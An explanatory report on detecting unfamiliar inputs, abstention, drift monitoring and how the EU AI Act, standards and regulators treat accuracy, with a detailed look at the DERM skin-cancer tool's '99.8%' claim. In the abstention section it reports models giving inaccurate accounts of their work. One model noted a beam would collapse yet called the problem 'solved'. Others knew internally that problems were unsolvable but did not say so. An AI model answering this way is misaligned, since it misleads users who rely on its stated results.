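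Detection can be impossible even without overlap, but Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which it can be learned. When there is no overlap and the detector is a fully connected network (a basic design), detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem doesn't guarantee success with a practical amount of data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Useful detectors therefore remain possible in theory, although none can work everywhere.

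### Conformal prediction and selective answering

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, the developer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right class, and then finds the 90th smallest score, $q$. For a new image, the system lists every class whose own score, $1-p_c$, is at most $q$. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it ranks 90th or lower, so that the list contains the right class, is therefore at least 90%. More generally, for a chosen error rate $\alpha$,

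$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which here does not refer to the variety of the training data. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because a bad model produces longer lists. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases are equally likely to occur in any order.

Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose a pedestrian detector's prediction sets contain the right answer for 92% of daytime images and 52% of night images. If 5% of the calibration images are night images, coverage is $0.95\times92\%+0.05\times52\%=90\%$, as promised. If 40% of the images in use are night images, coverage falls to 76%. Importance weights can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the developer knows the correct weights and the calibration data include night images. They can't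 help with an object from a new class, because the right answer isn't on the model's list of classes.

The same ranking argument can be used to set an alarm threshold that flags at most 5% of future familiar inputs, but this doesn't guarantee any limit on how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm will miss.

In selective answering, the system responds only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. If a developer fixes the threshold in advance and finds 20 errors among 1,000 test answers above it, the error rate for answers above the threshold is below about 2.9% with 95% confidence, assuming later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If an unfamiliar kind of input makes the model confidently wrong, those errors pass the threshold and the bound no longer holds.

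### Questions that have no answer

Language models face a related problem when a question is unanswerable or rests on a false premise. The words may be familiar, so a detector for unusual text would help little. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions such as how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% less likely, on average, to abstain when they should. Those models are now old, and some newer ones do much better.

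*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems in which some beams would collapse under the stated load and some spinning disks would burst. The prompt did not warn that any design might be impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. The older Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test. In one reply, it wrote that the load exceeded the collapse limit but still reported the problem as "solved". Some of the beam problems left an assumption unstated, but stating it raised Opus 5's rejections only to 4 of 20.

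When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether a load or speed was feasible, it rejected every impossible design in a new set of 40 and no feasible ones. The designs it rejected included those it accepted when asked for a full answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in earlier reasoning models, which recognised internally that a problem was unsolvable but did not state this in their answers. An engineering program could therefore use a separate prompt to check feasibility before requesting a solution.

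That remedy doesn't work for every model. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. When asked directly whether the premise was sound, four models separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.67, and a fifth did worse than chance. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a small model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, though it wrongly declined only 0.7% of answerable questions.

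A model that answers more factual questions correctly isn't necessarily better at declining the ones it would get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A model's hallucination rate on this test is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. On the current leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful.

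### Drift across many inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs checks one input at a time, while a drift monitor compares a whole batch with the training data. To make that comparison, developers use a two-sample test, which measures the difference between two batches and estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The MAUVE score also compares collections of prompts, but it doesn't by itself give that probability.

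The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of several in DataEval, compares a single measurement, such as image brightness. For every brightness level, it takes the share of images in each batch that are darker, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D=\sup_x\,|F_{\text{new}}(x)-F_{\text{train}}(x)|.$$

Suppose a developer compares the brightness of 500 training images with that of 500 images from this week. The gap is largest at a brightness level where 30% of the training images and 45% of the new ones are darker, which makes $D$ 0.15. If both batches came from the same distribution, $D$ would exceed about 0.086 only 5% of the time, so the developer concludes that brightness has changed.

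One bizarre image among the 500 would change $D$ by at most 0.002 and go unnoticed. Conversely, a detector that checks inputs one at a time may accept every image in a drifting batch, because each dusk scene is ordinary and only their number has changed.

Input drift does not always reduce accuracy. The pedestrian detector, for example, makes errors on 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If the share of night images falls from 40% to 20% in summer, a drift test will raise an alarm even though the overall error rate has fallen from 9.2% to 5.6%. Very large batches also make trivial differences statistically significant. With 50,000 images on each side, a gap of 0.009 is significant. For one of its tests, DataEval therefore treats any batch as having at most 75 cases, so that only a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations or more raises an alarm.

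Developers can instead monitor the model's uncertainty, which avoids flagging changes that don't affect its predictions. DataEval warns that this method misses inputs the model confidently gets wrong. Neither method reliably detects concept shift, so developers still need to check a sample of recent cases against the right answers.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safer alternative, known as a fallback. EU law lists fail-safe plans among the ways to make a high-risk system robust.

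Refusing to answer helps when someone else can answer in time and the delay does little harm. Otherwise, it can shift the burden to the user, as it did for the Thai patients whose eye photographs Google's system rejected.

A safe stop helps if standing still is less dangerous than continuing. A delivery robot on a pavement can stop almost anywhere, but a car on a freeway may first have to reach the shoulder, so it must still understand enough of the scene to get there. The system must also flag the unfamiliar input early, because a car at 60 mph needs about 50 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once.

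Handing over to a person works when that person has the time, information and attention to do better than the system. A radiologist can spend several minutes on a flagged X-ray, but a safety driver may have only a second. People also make mistakes. A remote worker, for example, wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. Frequent false alarms make careful review harder. At the 5% threshold in the earlier example, reviewers would receive 535 alarms a day. At two minutes per alarm, they would spend nearly 18 hours a day in total to find 40 unfamiliar inputs, and might well start approving cases without looking closely.

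A drift alarm calls for a different response, because there may be no single input to refuse. The developer can label a random sample of recent cases to check whether accuracy has fallen. If it has, the developer can retrain the model on newer data or adjust it for the new outcome rates, and meanwhile avoid using it in conditions where it now fails.

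## What laws and standards require

Laws are beginning to cover test data, accuracy targets and fallbacks. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent assessment under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a melanoma detector to count as high-risk because EU law would treat it as a medical device that needs such an assessment.

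### Data under Article 10

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also reflect the places, circumstances and behaviour specific to the setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Providers must state what they assume the data measure, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and look for harmful biases. They must also identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

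Suppose a provider trains an eye-screening system on well-lit hospital photographs and sells it to small clinics, where many pictures are dim, as they were in Thailand. Under Article 10, the provider would have to compare the two settings, identify that dim pictures are missing and decide how to address the gap, for example by collecting some or by telling clinics that they need a darkened room.

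Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative", but it doesn't specify whether that means matching the population's proportions or covering every kind of case. It also requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, which fits either meaning. Several datasets can meet the requirement in combination, so a provider could oversample rare cases for training and keep a proportional set for estimating overall accuracy. The Act also doesn't define "sufficiently". If 3% of a clinic's patients have very dark skin, it doesn't settle whether 3% of the images is enough or whether the provider needs some minimum number.

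Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and moved an existing exception for bias checks into a new Article 4a. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers providers of other systems and deployers, the organisations that use a system, but does not require them to look for bias. Anyone who relies on the exception must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. They also may not pass it to other parties, which could make it harder to give an outside auditor a dataset labelled by ethnicity.

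### Accuracy, robustness and testing

Three other parts of the Act cover a system's performance. Article 15 sets the requirements for accuracy and robustness, Article 9 requires testing, and Annex IV lists what the provider must document. The table summarises passages from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page and the European Commission's *Article 9* and *Annex IV* pages.

| Provision | What the provider must do | What the provider decides |
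|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Test before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance | Which metrics and thresholds suit the purpose |
| Article 15(1) | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and keep to it throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate |
| Article 15(3) | Declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use | Which metrics are relevant |
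| Article 15(4) | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Whether to use backups or fail-safe plans |
| Annex IV(3) | Document accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall | Which groups to distinguish |
| Annex IV(4) | Explain why the metrics suit the system | How to justify them |

No row contains a number. A provider could comply with 85% accuracy in one use and break the law with 99% in another.

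The rule about thresholds is still useful, because a provider that has to set the threshold before the test can't lower it after a bad result. The Act doesn't define a "probabilistic threshold", but a natural reading is a maximum failure rate with a stated confidence level, such as fewer than 1% of melanomas missed, with 95% confidence. Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports, so an inspector could check whether the threshold came before the result.

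Article 15(4) is the closest the Act comes to a rule on edge cases. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, but doesn't mention rare inputs or distribution shift, and it makes fail-safe plans optional. Article 9 fills part of the gap by requiring providers to analyse known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A provider of melanoma software, for example, can foresee a melanoma under a toenail. For situations nobody foresaw, the Act relies on monitoring after release, and Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks that emerge from the monitoring data.

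Article 15(4) also covers systems that continue to learn in use. Their own outputs can influence later training data, as when a hospital model learns from treatment decisions that followed its earlier alerts. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system. Article 15(5) separately covers resistance to deliberate attacks.

### Start dates and exemptions

These duties don't bind anyone yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than originally planned. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not yet set up enforcement authorities. Once the rules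 apply, a company that violates them can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

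A model trained on old data may need retraining as patients, cameras or habits change. This exemption could discourage providers from retraining, because the amendment doesn't settle whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant design change.

The Act's data and accuracy rules don't apply directly to some products. Cars and aircraft are covered by their own EU safety laws, which are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements eventually, and the July amendment moved machinery into the same category. Medical devices remain under the Act, though the Commission can limit duties that duplicate equally strict device rules. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for the Annex IV documentation.

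### What "99.8% accuracy" meant for one skin cancer tool

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that whether a system is accurate enough depends on four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the acceptance threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which harms are tolerable, and the Act leaves all four largely to the provider. Their main example is the skin cancer app claimed to be 99.8% accurate.

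The claim comes from the Associated Press headline *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), about DERM, a tool from the British company Skin Analytics. NHS England had already published detailed results for DERM in *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), which covers 33,693 skin lesions that the tool assessed in ten hospital services between April 2022 and January 2024. Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Act didn't apply to this use, but the figures show how much depends on the provider's choices.

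| | DERM answered "melanoma" | DERM answered "not melanoma" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 776 | 59 | 835 |
| Not melanoma | 5,973 | 26,885 | 32,858 |
| Total | 6,749 | 26,944 | 33,693 |

The 99.8% figure is DERM's negative predictive value, the share of its "not melanoma" answers that were correct (26,885 of 26,944). Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that were correct, was only 82.1%, lower than a program would have scored by answering "not melanoma" every time.

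| Measure | DERM | Always "not melanoma" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Recall | 92.9% | 0% |
| Precision | 11.5% | Undefined |

Judging by recall, DERM is clearly the better tool, but the two have nearly the same negative predictive value. Only 2.5% of these lesions were melanomas, so even random answers would have had a negative predictive value of about 97.5%.

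The headline also referred to ruling out cancer, but the 99.8% figure covers only melanoma. The figure was 99.6% when NHS England also counted squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer.

Under the AI Act, a provider that advertised "99.8%" would also have to name the metric in the instructions for use and explain in its documentation why that metric suits the system. The provider could easily defend negative predictive value for a tool used mainly to discharge patients with harmless conditions, and Article 15 would not require it to report recall as well.

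**Balance.** Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that one missed melanoma is as bad as $U$ false alarms. DERM's errors then add up to $59U+5{,}973$, and those of the program that always answers "not melanoma" to $835U$. DERM comes out ahead when

$$U>\frac{5{,}973}{835-59}\approx 7.7.$$

Most people would put $U$ far above 8, since a false alarm usually leads to an examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can kill. But $U$ can't be calculated from the data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some philosophers would object to any such exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service.

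Combined scores also set a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, though less visibly. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and for DERM it is 87.4%. If the two values were swapped, the score would stay the same, but the tool would miss 152 melanomas instead of 59. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately, although the provider then has to choose a threshold for each.

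**Test data.** Annex IV requires accuracy by group, but DERM's results show that such a figure can rest on very few cases. Only 976 of the lesions were on the two darkest of six skin types. DERM missed no melanoma among them, so its negative predictive value was 100%. But melanoma is rarer on dark skin. If one in 500 of these lesions was a melanoma, DERM had about two to find, far too few to measure recall. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* reports that the institute, which advises the health service on new treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years while researchers collect more evidence. During that time, a health professional must also review the results of patients with black or brown skin, because DERM's performance for them is less certain.

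DERM still referred 19 of the 59 melanomas in the table to a dermatologist, because it suspected another serious condition. Results also varied by place. Birmingham supplied only about a third of the lesions but 23 of the 40 melanomas that DERM did not flag. NHS England could not explain this from the data, but notes that Birmingham's hospitals receive difficult cases from elsewhere. Article 10's rule on the setting of use is meant to address such differences.

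The recorded diagnoses were imperfect. They came from clinicians, with biopsy results for some lesions, so a melanoma that both the tool and the dermatologist missed could appear in the table as a correct "not melanoma". Patients returned with 24 of the lesions after being discharged, on average 16 months later. One was a melanoma, which may have developed in the meantime.

The way a provider divides its data can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If some photographs of a patient's moles are in the training data and others are in the test data, the test no longer measures performance on new patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing the data by patient, though this makes it harder to balance the two sets on features of individual images.

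The AI Act sets no numerical performance threshold, but NHS England proposed a negative predictive value of at least 99%. It based this on dermatologists who examined patients in person, whose negative predictive value was 98.9% where melanoma was about as common as in DERM's data. That figure comes from two studies in which dermatologists missed 13 of a total of 47 melanomas.

The 99% target is loose. With the same number of correct "not melanoma" answers, DERM could have missed 271 of the 835 melanomas, nearly a third, and still passed. Where fewer than 1% of lesions are melanomas, a program that always answers "not melanoma" also passes. A law that required only the 99% would therefore allow some very poor tools. NHS England knew that the measure depends on how common the disease is, and advised using the target as a starting point alongside others, including recall.

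The right threshold also depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. A system that takes over those checks should be better than the dermatologists. If the same system only helps family doctors, who would otherwise judge the moles alone, lower performance may be acceptable.

### Harmonised standards

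The EU leaves the technical detail of its product laws to harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but then has to show that the method meets those requirements. In either case, the company remains responsible for complying with the law.

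In its request for standards under the AI Act, the Commission explained that "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, not the statistical metric of the same name. Providers can therefore choose recall, error in millimetres or any other measure that fits the task.

The two most relevant planned standards here are prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, and prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, the period for national comments on prEN 18229-2 closed on 6 January 2026. Separate projects on accuracy and on robustness opened in August 2026, so the two topics may end up in separate standards.

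CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026, including publishing a draft directly after a positive vote (Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*). But in July 2026, EU lawmakers still gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The standard on accuracy is meant to describe how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will set an acceptable level of accuracy, because European standards bodies tend to avoid ethical questions and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. Existing international standards are similar. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, on testing AI-based systems, calls for testers to justify their metrics by the risks involved but doesn't prescribe which ones to use.

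The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks distinguishes statistical tests, trials under realistic conditions and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. For one photograph of a mole, a formal method might prove that the network gives the same answer, though not necessarily the right one, at every brightness from 10% below the original to 10% above it. An ordinary test could only try some of those levels. But the proof covers only changes that an engineer has described mathematically, which is hard to do for an unfamiliar camera or an unusual kind of melanoma.

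### Medical devices in the United States

The US has no general law like the AI Act, and the FDA regulates medical AI under the same laws as other medical devices. A company must show that its device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on what to submit for AI-enabled devices. FDA guidance isn't binding, so a company can take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

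The draft recommends much of what Article 10 and Annex IV require. Companies should describe where their data came from, how they labelled it and how well it represents the intended patients. They should keep test data separate from development data, and report results for relevant subgroups with a measure of uncertainty. The draft also includes an example of a public summary, a short document with the main facts about a model. If companies widely adopted it, hospitals could more easily find the details on test sites and patients that most devices' public documents now lack.

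A company that expects to retrain or otherwise change its model can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the expected changes, how the company will test each one and what result would count as a pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The maker of a sepsis model could, for instance, commit to retraining it on recent records and releasing the new version only if recall and the share of correct alerts stay above stated levels. Annex IV of the AI Act also lets providers document planned changes in advance.

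### Automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have been more willing to set numbers, at least for narrowly defined situations. UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the US apply, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. In its original version, the car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that moved into its lane in plain view whenever the time to collision was longer than

$$\frac{v}{2\times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}}+0.35\ \mathrm{s},$$

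where $v$ is the difference in speed between the two vehicles in metres per second. The time to collision is how long they would take to meet if neither changed speed. The formula corresponds to a car that reacts within 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the difference is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres.

An engineer can test that requirement on a track, and a regulator can check the result without judging what is "appropriate". The rule is possible because the task is narrow and physics largely determines what a good driver could do. Nobody could write such a formula for every situation a driverless taxi meets in a city, so the UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Regulators also look at how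 the company manages safety, at results from simulation, tracks and public roads, and at reports on the vehicles once they are in service.

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The Uber car in Tempe, for example, had working sensors, but its design didn't account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Under the standard, engineers should make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It deals with edge cases more directly than the other standards discussed here, but it sets no universal limit on how much risk may remain.

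UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. Koopman, the critic of Waymo's record around school buses, was its main technical author. A company that claims its cars stop for school buses would need an argument for that claim and evidence for each step of the argument, such as tests with different buses and lighting. It would also need indicators that could prove the claim wrong once the cars are in service, such as the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe an acceptable rate, but a company that tracked this indicator would have to count encounters, and those counts have been missing from the public record.

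US federal rules don't require a driverless car to meet either standard before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act when it finds a defect. States can add their own conditions. California requires permits for driverless cars, and in November 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, where they had been carrying passengers.

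### The dispute over open wording

Critics of the AI Act's open wording expect it to produce paperwork instead of safer systems. In most cases a provider may assess its own compliance, so it can pick a flattering metric, a convenient test set and a low threshold, and write a plausible justification for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that companies may fall back on the habits of machine learning research, where people compare models on a shared dataset instead of asking whether a model is good enough for a particular clinic. Outsiders may also lack the access or expertise to challenge the provider's choices. Under the EU's own guide to product rules, legal requirements should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. It is doubtful that the word "appropriate" is precise enough for them to do so.

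Defenders reply that no single threshold could fit a melanoma detector, an exam-marking program and a system that screens benefit claims. *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, ties the level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the level considered appropriate can rise as technology improves. A threshold set in 2024 might already be too low for some tasks, and companies would have little legal reason to exceed it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept the defenders' point that uniform thresholds can't work, and would rather see providers document their choices and regulators develop the expertise to question them.

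Laws and standards can set numerical thresholds for specific uses, although defenders of open wording are right that no single threshold suits every use. UN Regulation 157 sets a number for one precisely described situation, and a health service can set targets for one kind of tool. Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could lead to similar targets. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing these benchmarks or methods.

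Narrow targets can still be badly chosen, as DERM's 99% shows. Regulators could guard against this by requiring providers to publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives behind their metrics, for each main group of patients and each test site. Anyone could then calculate recall, precision or accuracy, and decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one melanoma. Annex IV already requires much of the underlying work, but the results go into documentation for authorities and assessors, not a public report.
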